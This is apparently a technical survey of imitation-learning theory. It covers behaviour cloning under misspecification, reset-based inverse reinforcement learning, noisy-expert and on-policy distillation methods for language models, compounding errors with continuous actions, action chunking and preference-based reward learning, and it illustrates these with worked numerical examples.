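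Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a similar approach that doesn't require a small state space or a deterministic expert. In their bound, the number of demonstrations grows with the variance of the expert's total reward, the number of practice episodes grows with the variance of the total reward during practice, and both grow with the inverse square of the target gap. They prove that when demonstrations are scarce, no algorithm can avoid this growth in practice episodes. Learning a reward can therefore save many demonstrations, but only a learner with a fast simulator or known transitions can do so without lengthy practice.

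## When the learner cannot copy the expert exactly

The guarantees for cloning with the log loss assume that the policy class Π contains the expert's policy. This assumption fails when a self-driving car learns from a human driver who reacts to things the car's sensors don't detect. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* lists other common causes. Simulated experts for legged robots often have exact information about their surroundings that a real robot lacks, humanoid robots can't move exactly as people do, and wear and tear gives two robots of the same model slightly different limbs. In all these cases Π is misspecified, and some error remains however much data or computation the learner has.

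### An error that more demonstrations cannot remove

Suppose a pothole appears at one step in 1,000. The human driver sees it and steers around it at full speed, but the car's sensors miss it. The car's data therefore show the driver swerving 0.1% of the time for no apparent reason, and a clone can only copy this frequency. The clone swerves at random moments, which we can assume does no harm, and hits almost every pothole. A car that hits one earns no reward for the rest of the drive.

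Over 100 steps the clone loses 4.9 points, as in the earlier example with ε = 0.001. But ε now has a part ε_stat that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part ε_mis that doesn't, so the cloning bound becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (ε_mis + ε_stat)·H²

Potholes appear in about one in ten 100-step demonstrations, so training would remove these mistakes if Π contained the expert's policy. But no policy in Π can respond to potholes, so the error per step stops falling and the extra factor of H returns.

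Now suppose the car can also drive slowly, which earns 0.99 per step and gets it over potholes undamaged.

| H | Gap of the fast car | Gap of the slow car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 502 | 12 |

The slow car does better on any drive longer than about 20 steps, and its gap to the human driver grows only linearly. Cloning never finds this policy because the human driver never drives slowly. A learner that practises with a reward for progress can compare the two policies' total rewards and slow down.

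With a learned reward, the outcome depends on the class F of candidate rewards, as in the three-row task. If F contains only the reward for progress, the imitation game selects the slow car on long drives. If F also contains a reward for high speed, the slow car scores one point per step less than the expert under that reward, and the game selects the fast car, as cloning does.

### How much the log loss amplifies the error

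Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the clone with the policy in Π closest to the expert. Let D²_min be that policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert, measured on whole trajectories. They prove that minimising the log loss can select a policy whose squared distance is of order H times D²_min, even with unlimited data.

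The proof uses an example with two candidates. Suppose a model must answer each prompt with 100 letters. The right answer is all a's, except for one prompt in 1,000 that requires all b's. Candidate A is perfect on the other prompts, but on the rare one it gives each b a probability of only 1/10. Candidate B is perfect on the rare prompt, but on another 23% of prompts it gets the first letter wrong one time in five. Candidate A therefore fails on 0.1% of prompts and candidate B on 4.6%.

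The log loss still favours B. On the rare prompt, A has a loss of log 10 for each of the 100 letters, or 230 in total, which averages 0.23 over all prompts. B's loss on the prompts where it can slip is log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22, which averages 0.05 over all prompts. B scores better because the log loss adds a penalty for every token, while a wrong answer can lose the reward only once. With 200 letters, B could be prone to slip on 46% of prompts and still have the lower log loss, even though it would fail 92 times as often as A.

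In general, let W be the largest ratio between the probability that the expert gives an action and the probability that a candidate gives it. Rohatgi and colleagues train several clones on separate parts of the data and use the rest to choose among them. Up to constants, this gives

D² ≤ log(|Π|W)·log(1/δ)/n + H·log W·D²_min

For a deterministic expert, the gap is at most 4R·D², so with dense reward the part of the gap that more data can't remove is of order H²·log W·D²_min. If a candidate gives zero probability to something the expert does, W is infinite and the bound is useless. When a small model learns from a larger one, the larger model's token probabilities are often available, and mixing a little of them into the small model's predictions during training replaces log W with log(Hn).

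### What it costs to do better

A statistical method called the ρ-estimator reduces the factor H·log W to a constant. It compares candidates in pairs on whole trajectories and converts each probability ratio into a score between −1 and 1, so one disastrous trajectory can't outweigh many small errors. In the example, it selects A. It needs no practice and no queries to the expert, but Rohatgi and colleagues consider it impractical for large policy classes, because each candidate must be compared with whichever other candidate scores best against it, and the score depends on a product of H ratios.

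They also show that a better per-token loss can't replace it. Any method that fits the policy one step at a time can be worse than the best candidate by a factor of order H, even with the expert's exact probabilities. The result covers some interactive methods too, including Ross and Bagnell's early method of training a separate policy for each step. However, in the problem used to prove this, D²_min is only 2⁻ᴴ, so the error is still tiny when multiplied by H. The steps in that problem also share no parameters, unlike those of a language model.

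Rohatgi and colleagues study models that compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features, like a language model in which only the last layer is trained. If the expert belongs to this class, ordinary cloning finds a good policy in polynomial time. If it doesn't, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of H, under the standard cryptographic assumption that recovering a hidden parity rule from noisy examples is hard. A factor of √H might still be possible, and the result doesn't cover learners that have the expert's token probabilities.

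More computation can reduce the factor gradually. If there are only two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues' method can fit blocks of K tokens at a time, which lowers the factor from H to about H/K. For a 1,000-token text and blocks of ten, the factor falls from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants. But the data and running time grow exponentially with the block length.

None of these methods would select the slow car, because they all look for the policy closest to the expert, and the slow car differs from the expert on every drive. The fast car differs only when there is a pothole, which happens on 10% of 100-step drives and 70% of 1,200-step drives. Even a method with a constant factor would therefore select the fast car, with its quadratic gap. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this way of measuring misspecification may be too pessimistic when the reward has a known structure.

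Another remedy needs a simulator but no further queries to the expert. The learner practises in the simulator, and training then gives more weight to the demonstrations that resemble the states it visited. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, recommend such corrections for a "Goldilocks" range of tasks, too hard for plain cloning but still feasible. Their methods require a limit on how much more often the learner visits a state than the expert does. The expert must also be able to recover from a mistake in one step, which Spencer and colleagues admit is often a very strong requirement. The fast car meets neither requirement, since the expert never visits the state after a crash and couldn't recover from it.

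A learner could also stop when it is unsure. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) run one policy that fits the demonstrations and stop when any of a few other policies that also fit them would act differently. Their guarantee weakens gradually as the policy class becomes more misspecified. This can help on an unfamiliar road, but not with the potholes, because all the policies receive the same sensor readings and nothing in those readings would lead them to act differently.

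### Starting practice from the expert's states

Choosing by reward requires practice, sometimes an extremely large amount. In the earlier task where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a reward-matching learner may have to search among 3¹⁰⁰ sequences. Swamy and colleagues avoid this search in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* by starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations. This requires a simulator that can begin in any state, which for a language model only means starting from part of a recorded answer.

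One of their algorithms works backwards through the task:

1. Place the learner in states that the expert reached at the last step, and choose a policy for that step.
2. Place it in states from the step before, try random actions there, and let the policy already chosen finish the episode.
3. Choose the policy for this step that brings the whole remaining run closest to the expert's under every reward in F.
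4. Repeat until the first step.

At each stage the learner only has to compare actions in states that the expert reached, so it never has to find them by trial and error. Each stage needs practice of order H³A²/ε² for A actions and an error of ε, apart from a factor for the sizes of the classes. With three actions, 100 steps and a target gap of 5 points, all the stages together take about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps. That is still far too many in practice, but the total grows as a power of H, while the number of sequences grows exponentially.

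The bound on the gap is now εH², as for cloning. Suppose the first step of a 100-step drive runs beside a cliff, and the learner drives off it with probability 0.1 but makes no other mistakes. A real drive always begins at the cliff, so the learner loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 points on average. In training, only one run in 100 starts there, so the average loss over all training runs is 0.1 points, or ε = 0.001 per step of the task. εH² is then 0.001 × 100² = 10, which equals the learner's average loss on a real drive.

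If every practice run began at the true start, the measured error would be 0.1 per step, and the linear bound would give the same 10 points. The resets make a serious mistake look small in the training error without making this policy any worse. A learner that stops training at a low error may therefore stop too early.

Resets can still be much better than cloning, because each practice run continues to the end of the task. In the three-row task, for example, the learner finds through practice that moving up first protects the reward from a later mistake.

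Swamy and colleagues also propose FILTER, which starts some practice runs from the expert's states and the rest from the normal starting states. Its performance gap to the expert is at most the smaller of εH² and ε_r·H, where ε is the error on runs from the expert's states and ε_r is the error on normal runs. But low average error on the mixture doesn't guarantee that either error is low, so they couldn't prove a stronger bound.

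The researchers tested FILTER with 25 demonstrations per task. Because cloning matches the expert under these conditions, they made the walking tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies faster than the same method without resets on four of the five tasks. Resetting half the time worked best for walking, while resetting every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest.

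### Why some structure is necessary

The analysis by Swamy and colleagues assumes that the learner can follow the expert's path. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* drops this assumption and begins with a lower bound by Jia and colleagues. In tasks with two actions and H steps, for some policy classes Π with up to 2ᴴ members, any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to the size of Π to get within 1/4 of the optimum. This holds whether it queries a simulator or an expert who reports the exact value of every action. For the largest class at H = 100, that is about 10³⁰ queries, although log|Π| is only 69.

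The difficulty is the amount of interaction and computation, not the number of demonstrations. To show this, *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* describes a tournament method, STILE. For every pair of policies in Π, STILE finds the function of state and action that best tells the two apart. It then compares each policy's average of every such function with the average in the demonstrations, and keeps the policy whose largest discrepancy is smallest. In a discounted task,

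J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ 3·d_min + a term of order √(log(|Π|/δ)/M) ] / (1 − γ)

where M is the number of recorded state-action pairs and d_min is the smallest distance between how often a policy in Π and the expert visit each state and action. The factor of 3 comes from the triangle inequality. Apart from sampling error, the winner is at most as far from the data as the closest policy is, so the winner and the closest policy are at most 2·d_min apart, and the closest policy is a further d_min from the expert.

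This bound is linear in the effective horizon if d_min stays fixed, but the tournament is infeasible. The car with 500 states and three actions has 3⁵⁰⁰ policies, or roughly 10⁴⁷⁷ pairs to compare. STILE would also keep the fast car, because it selects the behaviour most like the expert's.

### Policy completeness

The proposed way out is a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness, which concerns the learner's ability to improve and doesn't require it to match the expert's actions. For a policy π and a reward r, let the advantage A(s, a) be how much total reward the learner gains by taking action a in state s instead of following π, if it follows π afterwards. The completeness error is

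ε_Π = max over π ∈ Π, r ∈ F of { E[ maxₐ A(s, a) ] − max over π′ ∈ Π of E[ A(s, π′(s)) ] }

with s drawn from the expert's states. The first term inside the braces is the largest possible gain from changing one action, with free choice of action in each state. The other is the largest gain that a policy in Π can achieve. Their difference is the improvement that the learner can't represent, and ε_Π is its worst value over all policies and rewards.

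In the pothole example, if the car can only drive fast and F contains only the reward for progress, the best single change is to swerve when there is a pothole. This would gain an average of 0.049 points over the states of a 100-step drive, but the car can achieve none of that gain, so ε_Π = 0.049. On a 1,200-step drive, ε_Π rises to 0.42 because each crash loses more points. If the car can also drive slowly, it always has an option at most 0.01 points worse than the best action, so ε_Π is at most 0.01 for a drive of any length. Adding a reward for high speed to F would raise ε_Π again.

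The algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between updating the reward gradually and improving the policy from chosen starting states. With unlimited expert data and expert-state resets, the average of its policies satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε_opt + H·√(log|F|/k)

where ε_opt is the error of the policy search and k is the number of reward updates.

The reward updates have the no-regret property, so the average gap under the true reward exceeds the average gap under the rewards chosen during training by at most H·√(log|F|/k). By the performance difference lemma, each gap under the training rewards is a sum of advantages over the expert's states. At each step, the expert's action gains at most maxₐ A(s, a). The policy search ends when no policy in Π can gain more than H·ε_opt, so the expert can gain at most H·ε_opt + ε_Π. Summing over H steps gives the other two terms.

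More reward updates shrink the regret term, and a more accurate policy search, with ε_opt = 1/H, makes the search term linear in H. Neither change reduces the misspecification term, H·ε_Π. In the pothole example, this term exactly equals each car's gap, which is 4.9 for the car that can only drive fast and 1 for the car that can also slow down. The bound is therefore linear in H only if ε_Π doesn't grow with H, a condition that is hard to check in practice because it involves every policy and every candidate reward. In the worst case, ε_Π = H and the bound is quadratic again.

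When expert data is limited, GUITAR can also take starting states from recordings of a weaker policy, without using those recordings to learn the reward. This helps only if the weaker policy visits the expert's states often enough. If it visits some of them half as often as the expert does, the theorem guarantees a benefit only when the expert data contains fewer than about log(|Π||F|/δ) state-action pairs, even with unlimited extra recordings.

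### Experiments with blocked routes and different bodies

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* experimentally compares cloning with three versions of the same reward-matching method. One version starts practice at the normal start, one in the expert's states (FILTER), and one in other chosen states (GUITAR).

In one maze, the expert steers a four-legged robot to the goal through the top hallway and earns 1.0. A block closes this route to the learner, which can earn at most 0.9 by taking the bottom hallway. Each method had 100,000 state-action pairs from the expert. GUITAR also had 100,000 pairs from a policy that used the bottom hallway, and it was the only interactive method to solve the maze. Practising from the expert's states didn't help, because most of them lie on a route the learner can't take.

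The researchers gave GUITAR a lot of help. The extra recordings came from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning in the learner's own maze, so they contained the route the learner had to find. The researchers also made the reward depend only on the robot's horizontal position. If the reward had used the robot's full position, it could have penalised the bottom hallway simply because the expert never went there, just as a reward for high speed penalises the slow car.

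Another test changed the learner's body. The simulated humanoid had a right thigh 50% larger than the expert's, and its left knee could bend between −100° and 50° instead of −160° and −2°. These changes made the expert's states impossible for the learner, so FILTER couldn't run. On both the humanoid and a two-legged walker, the learner learned faster when it started from 100,000 recorded states and actions of a good policy for its own body. Cloning consistently did poorly.

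The choice of starting states can matter even without misspecification. In a larger maze, starting from states in the expert's shorter runs (under 500 steps) worked about as well as using all of its runs, but starting only from the longer runs failed. The shorter runs were concentrated closer to the goal.

These tests support starting the learner from states that it can reach and that lie on a good route. They do not test the bound directly, because they neither measured ε_Π nor varied H. In one test without a simulator that could start in any state, the learner had less than one full episode of expert data, and a clone first drove the robot to the intended starting states. For the humanoid, with only 100 expert state-action pairs, the clone was too poor to reach those states, and the modified starts made no visible difference.

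## Noisy experts and continuous actions

The guarantee for cloning with the log loss assumes the demonstrations are clean samples of the expert's behaviour and the clone can match the expert's actions exactly. If the expert makes random mistakes, the number of demonstrations the clone needs can grow exponentially with H. When actions are continuous, as in steering, a tiny copying error can grow exponentially as the task goes on.

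The first problem may explain why a language model trained to copy a teacher model tends to learn better from feedback on its own text than from fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote. This happens even when the two models have the same architecture, so misspecification can't be the reason. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman et al.) suggests that the teacher makes random mistakes, and that the student should aim for what the teacher would do without them.

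### The noisy-expert model

At each step, the noisy expert follows a good policy π* with probability 1 − η and a noise distribution ν with probability η:

π_η(action | state) = (1 − η)·π*(action | state) + η·ν(action | state)

The learner trains only on actions from the noisy expert π_η, but its performance gap is still J(π*) − J(π̂). The noise could be typos in human text or poor tokens that a model samples by chance.

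A noisy action changes every later state. Suppose that each action is noisy with probability η = 0.05, that any noisy action takes the car off the road for good, and that H = 100. A demonstration then stays on the road to the end with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0059, or about one time in 169. The good policy never leaves the road, so the learner has to know how to steer on the road at step 100, but almost no demonstration shows this.

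Sriraman and colleagues first suppose that the learner knows η and ν. It can then choose the candidate whose noisy version makes the demonstrations most probable. The noisy versions of the chosen policy and the expert end up as close as in the clean case, but the clean policies may be much further apart. Up to constants, the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectories satisfies

D² ≤ (1 + ηκ)·(1 − η)^−(H+2)·log(|Π|/δ)/n

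where κ depends on the noise and equals 1 for deterministic policies. The factor (1 − η)^−H is one over the chance that a demonstration stays clean. The other two powers appear because noise also blurs each recorded action. It shrinks the difference between two policies' action probabilities by a factor of 1 − η, and the squared distance by up to the square of that.

| H | Chance of a clean demonstration, η = 0.05 | (1 − η)^−(H+2), η = 0.05 | (1 − η)^−(H+2), η = 0.001 |
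|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.59% | 187 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 31,600 | 1.2 |
| 1,200 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 |

The noise does little harm until η is larger than about 1/H. Sriraman and colleagues prove that above this level, every method that uses only recorded demonstrations needs exponentially many of them in the worst case, even if the noise is known and the expert is deterministic. Fitting a reward to the same demonstrations doesn't help. The worst case, however, requires late decisions that earlier steps give no information about.

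### Asking about the learner's own states

Now suppose the learner drives and the noisy expert only says what it would do. The noise can spoil a label, but it can't move the car. A learner that has stayed on the road for 99 steps gets a label at step 100 that is right at least 95% of the time, just as at step 1. Up to constants, the bound becomes

D² ≤ (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)²·D²_label

where D²_label compares the noisy expert's labels with those of an equally noisy version of the learner, on the learner's own trajectories. With κ = 1, the factor in front is 1.16, compared with 197 for recorded demonstrations. The ratio between them is (1 − η)^−H, or 169.

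The learner still has to make D²_label small. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, gives every candidate policy a weight. In each round it acts with the weighted mixture, asks for labels as it acts, and raises the weights of the candidates that best explain those labels. After n rounds, D² is at most of order H/(1 − η)·√(log|Π|/n) on average, so the number of rounds needed to reach a given D² grows with H² instead of exponentially.

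This guarantee isn't always better. Reaching D² = 0.05 in the 100-step example takes about 3,900·log|Π| trajectories when learning from recorded demonstrations and about 4.4 million·log|Π| rounds with NAIL, ignoring constants. NAIL's number is smaller only when episodes are longer than roughly 280 steps.

A second algorithm, NAILGUN, does much better when the good policy is deterministic, and it doesn't require η or ν as inputs. It always takes the mixture's most probable action. If the noise gives no single action a probability above c, the right label has probability at least 1 − η and each wrong one at most ηc. The right label is therefore the most common one whenever η(1 + c) < 1. With three actions and uniform noise, this holds for any η below 75%. NAILGUN's bound does not contain H, and in the 100-step example it needs about 23·log|Π| rounds.

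For a stochastic expert, removing H requires a condition called κ-domination. For every action that the expert or a candidate might take in a state, the action's probability under the noise must be at most κ times the sum of its probabilities under the expert and the candidate. Suppose one candidate brakes for no reason once in 10,000 steps, another never does, and the noise assigns braking a probability of one half. Here κ is 5,000. With η = 0.05, the candidates' noisy versions are very hard to tell apart, because they brake on 2.51% and 2.50% of steps. But on a 1,200-step drive, the first candidate has an 11% chance of braking at least once. Sriraman and colleagues prove that without a limit on κ, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to H on some problems.

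With κ-domination and known noise, there is a method whose bound has no explicit H, but its number of rounds is proportional to |Π| instead of log|Π|. For the car with 500 states and three steering actions, that is a factor of 3⁵⁰⁰ instead of about 549. It is an open question whether one method can avoid both the explicit H and the factor of |Π|. If the noise is unknown and the expert is stochastic, the problem may have no solution, because the labels of an expert who turns right 5% of the time are the same whether those turns are deliberate or mistakes.

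### On-policy distillation as reward-guided training

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* presents its online results as a theory of on-policy distillation, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced for language models. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes how probable it finds each token, given the text so far. In the most common version, each token earns

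r = log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.4, the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.02, the reward is −2.3, and training makes it less likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of distillation as reinforcement learning with a dense reward, because every token gets its own score.

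The average total reward is −KL(student ‖ teacher), which is at most zero and equals zero only when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. The method is therefore a form of interactive imitation, even though it uses reinforcement learning.

A token can receive credit for its own score alone or for the scores of later tokens too. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) notes that including later scores gives information about the future but can accumulate unreliable signals. In its experiments, training on only the first 10% of each response matched the gains from full responses and cut training time by up to 82%.

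Sriraman and colleagues change how the student generates text. In the standard method, the student samples its tokens at random, and these tokens both form the text so far and receive the scores. In the two versions of NAIL used in the experiments, the student always generates its most probable token, as it would when deployed, which keeps its sampling errors out of the text that the teacher evaluates. Training then compares the two models' full next-token distributions at each position. NAIL-F samples a token from the teacher and uses it as a label, while NAIL-R scores the student's tokens with the reward above.

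### Experiments with noisy teachers

The first test was a synthetic task, adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and writing down each running total. The teacher was a small transformer with almost perfect accuracy. In the noisy condition, each of its tokens had a 0.2 probability of being replaced by a random digit, and after the first wrong total all its later digits were random. Only about 0.3% of the 3 million noisy solutions in the training set, or roughly 9,000, were correct throughout.

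With this noisy teacher, both versions of NAIL reached 100% accuracy. Cloning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, which matches the theory for clean experts.

This form of noise suits NAIL very well because the teacher's answers become random once the student makes an error, so a student that samples its own tokens soon stops getting useful feedback. The same rule applied in the clean condition, where one standard method stayed near chance.

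The second test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which started at 9.09% accuracy. Sriraman and colleagues changed the teacher's sampling temperature instead of adding noise from a separate distribution. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 but none at temperature 4, where it wrote gibberish.

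With the temperature-1 teacher, all the online methods clearly beat cloning, and the best reached about 40% accuracy. This may be partly because the student was too small to represent the teacher. With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning and the standard methods ended at 0%, while NAIL-R improved on the student's starting accuracy. According to the paper's main text, NAIL-R was the only method that worked, but according to the appendix, NAIL-F improved too.

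A student can learn from a teacher with 0% accuracy because a higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order. If one token is 9,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is still about ten times as likely at temperature 4. The teacher fails because thousands of bad tokens together are more likely than the good one, and each bad token damages the text that follows. On sensible text written by the student, the teacher's probabilities still contain useful information.

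On-policy distillation can also fail because the teacher scores the student's text unreliably. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports how often the sign of the teacher's score for a token disagreed with whether the student's answer was correct. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, the rate was 30.6% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7% with a 30-billion one and 50.6% with a 235-billion one. The rate probably rises because a small student's text is less like what a larger teacher would write. A correct answer can contain poor tokens, so not every disagreement is a mistake by the teacher.

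*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) traces part of the fragility to the KL divergence with the student first. When a student learns from several teachers, minimising this divergence multiplies their probabilities, while fine-tuning on their text averages them. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a good teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.9. If a second teacher gives it 0.5, multiplying results in 0.75 and averaging in 0.70. If the second teacher instead gives it 0.0001, the results fall to 0.03 and 0.45. Distillation from a single teacher can face the same problem if training also keeps the student close to its starting policy, which then acts as a second teacher.

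### Why a near miss matters when actions are continuous

Counting wrong actions treats a clone that steers at 2.001° when the expert steers at 2° the same as one that steers off the road, even though the first clone's error is tiny. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show how large this gap can be with a simple class of smooth functions. After n examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right value, but the probability that it matches the value exactly is zero.

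The Hellinger distance has the same problem. Two deterministic policies that always differ slightly never produce the same trajectory, so the squared distance D² is 2, its maximum, however close the policies' actions are. The log-loss bound of Foster and colleagues is still correct, but it is informative only if D² shrinks as n grows, which doesn't happen here. A useful theory has to measure the distance between actions and account for how that distance affects later states.

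Let x be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose it changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = ±1.05·xₜ + uₜ

where u is the steering correction. The sign is always the same, but the learner doesn't know it. The expert does, and always cancels the deviation in one step. After the first step the expert is at the centre with u = 0, so the demonstrations don't reveal the sign.

Suppose a small error in the first step leaves the clone at x = 0.001. Close to the centre, any smooth policy that stays at x = 0 once there acts like u = kx for some k. Each step then multiplies the deviation by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, depending on which of the two possible cars the clone is driving. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.05 or more. For at least one of the cars, the deviation therefore reaches at least 0.13 after 100 steps and would reach 17 after 200.

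This car would drift away even if nobody steered. The more surprising result of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns systems that are stable both with the expert in control and under any fixed sequence of commands, meaning that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. They construct such systems where the training error can be as small as ε, but every smooth deterministic clone has an error of order 1.05ᴴ·ε in operation, up to a fixed limit. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help.

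The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. If the learner copies the expert in those states, any smooth response to unfamiliar deviations makes one of the two systems unstable.

If the system may be unstable without the expert, the factor can be 2ᴴ for every learner that has only demonstrations, even if its policy is random or uses memory. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a training error of one millionth could then ruin a 20-step task, ignoring constants.

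Both results cover inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning, as long as the learner can't interact with the system. Even knowing the true reward wouldn't help, because the learner doesn't know how the system responds. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. In the lane example, a single practice run away from the centre would reveal the sign.

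Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their hard stable system. As training went on, the cloned policy's validation loss fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the effects of random commands faded instead of building up. The system was designed to be hard, so the results don't show how common such failures are on real robots.

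### Executing several actions at a time

Robot engineers often use action chunking, in which the policy observes the state, chooses several actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can stop errors from compounding if the system is stable under fixed commands.

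Each time the clone observes the state, it may react wrongly and enlarge a deviation. The deviation shrinks while the clone carries out a fixed chunk of actions. Suppose each observation can multiply the deviation by 5 and each step of the chunk multiplies it by 0.8. With eight-step chunks, the total factor is 5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.84, so the deviation is smaller at the next observation. With four-step chunks, the factor is about 2, and errors would grow from chunk to chunk.

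Zhang and colleagues prove that if the clone predicts long enough chunks of actions, its error in operation is at most a constant times its training error, however long the task. Both errors are sums of squared distances over the whole task. The proof requires the clone to be stable in some model of the system, though the model needn't be accurate. The clone also has to execute the whole chunk, because predicting eight actions but using only the first doesn't have the same effect.

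Executing slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Robot arms suit chunking because a low-level controller usually moves the arm to each commanded position, which makes the system stable. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a running robot, because a fixed series of commands doesn't keep it running.

### Adding noise while the expert acts

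Unstable systems require different demonstration data. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, but record the action the expert intended. In the lane example, when a disturbance pushes the car to x = 0.1, the expert responds with −0.105 or +0.105, which immediately reveals the sign.

In the noisy-expert model, random actions ruin the demonstrations because the learner records the noisy actions and the expert may never return to a useful state. Here, by contrast, the labels are clean and the theory assumes that the expert can recover. On HalfCheetah, using the noisy actions as labels was catastrophic, while clean labels improved performance. A similar effect appeared by accident in the addition task, where a little noise sometimes helped cloning, probably because the student saw unusual states, but more noise destroyed the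 training signal.

If the expert keeps the system stable and both the policies and the dynamics are smooth, the clone's error when deployed is at most of order H/σ² times its training error, where σ is the size of the noise. The noise has to stay below a limit that depends on how smooth the system is. Half of the demonstrations should be free of noise, because noise can shift the expert's average path, and a clone trained only on noisy demonstrations may keep an error that more data can't remove.

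Adding noise to the expert's actions works because the clone's mistakes also enter the system through its actions. The noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest, so the data contain the most corrections there.

Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection. In the HalfCheetah tests, with enough noise, it worked about as well as more complicated methods that collect data in rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which sometimes did poorly because its early learners performed badly. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be unsuitable for robots doing very delicate work.

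### Rounding actions into tokens

Many recent robot models use the same architecture as language models, so they have to turn each continuous action into tokens. The simplest way is to divide the action's range into equal bins. The set of actions is then finite, and the log loss can work as it does for text, but every action has a rounding error ε_q that doesn't shrink with more demonstrations.

In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie show that this error need not compound exponentially. For a stochastic expert, the gap is at most of order

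H·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²·ε_q

The first term is the usual one for dense reward. The second is polynomial in H but can still be large. Ignoring constants, a rounding error of 0.01 in a 100-step task makes the second term 100, which is the whole reward. Reducing the term to 5 requires a rounding error of 0.0005.

The bound requires a stable system and a policy whose action probabilities change only slightly between nearby states. A deterministic expert can't meet the second requirement exactly, because its action may jump to the next bin. Cao and Xie therefore allow jumps of a few bin widths. Equal bins satisfy this weaker condition if the expert doesn't react too strongly to deviations, but bins that a neural network learns from the data may not satisfy it. In one example, a learned scheme had a tiny average rounding error on the expert's states, but the robot lost a constant fraction of the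 reward even with unlimited data.

A variant reduces the H²·ε_q term to H·ε_q. The learner also fits a model of the system's dynamics, simulates the whole task from the real starting state, then carries out the simulated actions without observing the real state again. This amounts to a single chunk of length H, so it needs the same kind of stability and a model that is accurate over the whole task. Cao and Xie suggest using it over shorter stretches.

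These polynomial bounds are compatible with the exponential results because the bounds exclude the hardest systems. Suppose the state moves by at most G times the largest change in the actions, and the expert's action changes by at most L times the change in the state. For equal bins and a deterministic expert, the H² term disappears if L·G is below a threshold smaller than 1. An error then shrinks each time it passes from the action to the state and back. In the hard stable systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, L·G is greater than 1.

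## When the reward is easier to learn than the policy

In the earlier sections, inverse reinforcement learning gained most of its advantage from interaction with the environment, through which a learner can find out how the environment responds or how to recover from a mistake. For a language model, the transitions are already known. Yet developers often get better results by fitting a reward to preference data and then optimising it than by fitting the policy directly to the same data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, and then look for the condition that fails in practice.

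### When both routes give the same policy

Developers usually fit a reward r to preference data with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The fitted reward is the one that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the policy's responses are. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's fitted reward.

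The direct route has no separate reward model. It replaces r(A) in the formula with log π(A), the sum of the log-probabilities of A's tokens, and picks the policy that makes the preferences most probable.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and 75% of people prefer A. The fitted rewards then differ by log 3. Reinforcement learning with the entropy bonus makes A three times as probable as B, so A has a probability of 75%. Fitting the policy directly to the preferences sets log π(A) − log π(B) to log 3, which gives the same probability. Without the entropy bonus, reinforcement learning would choose A every time.

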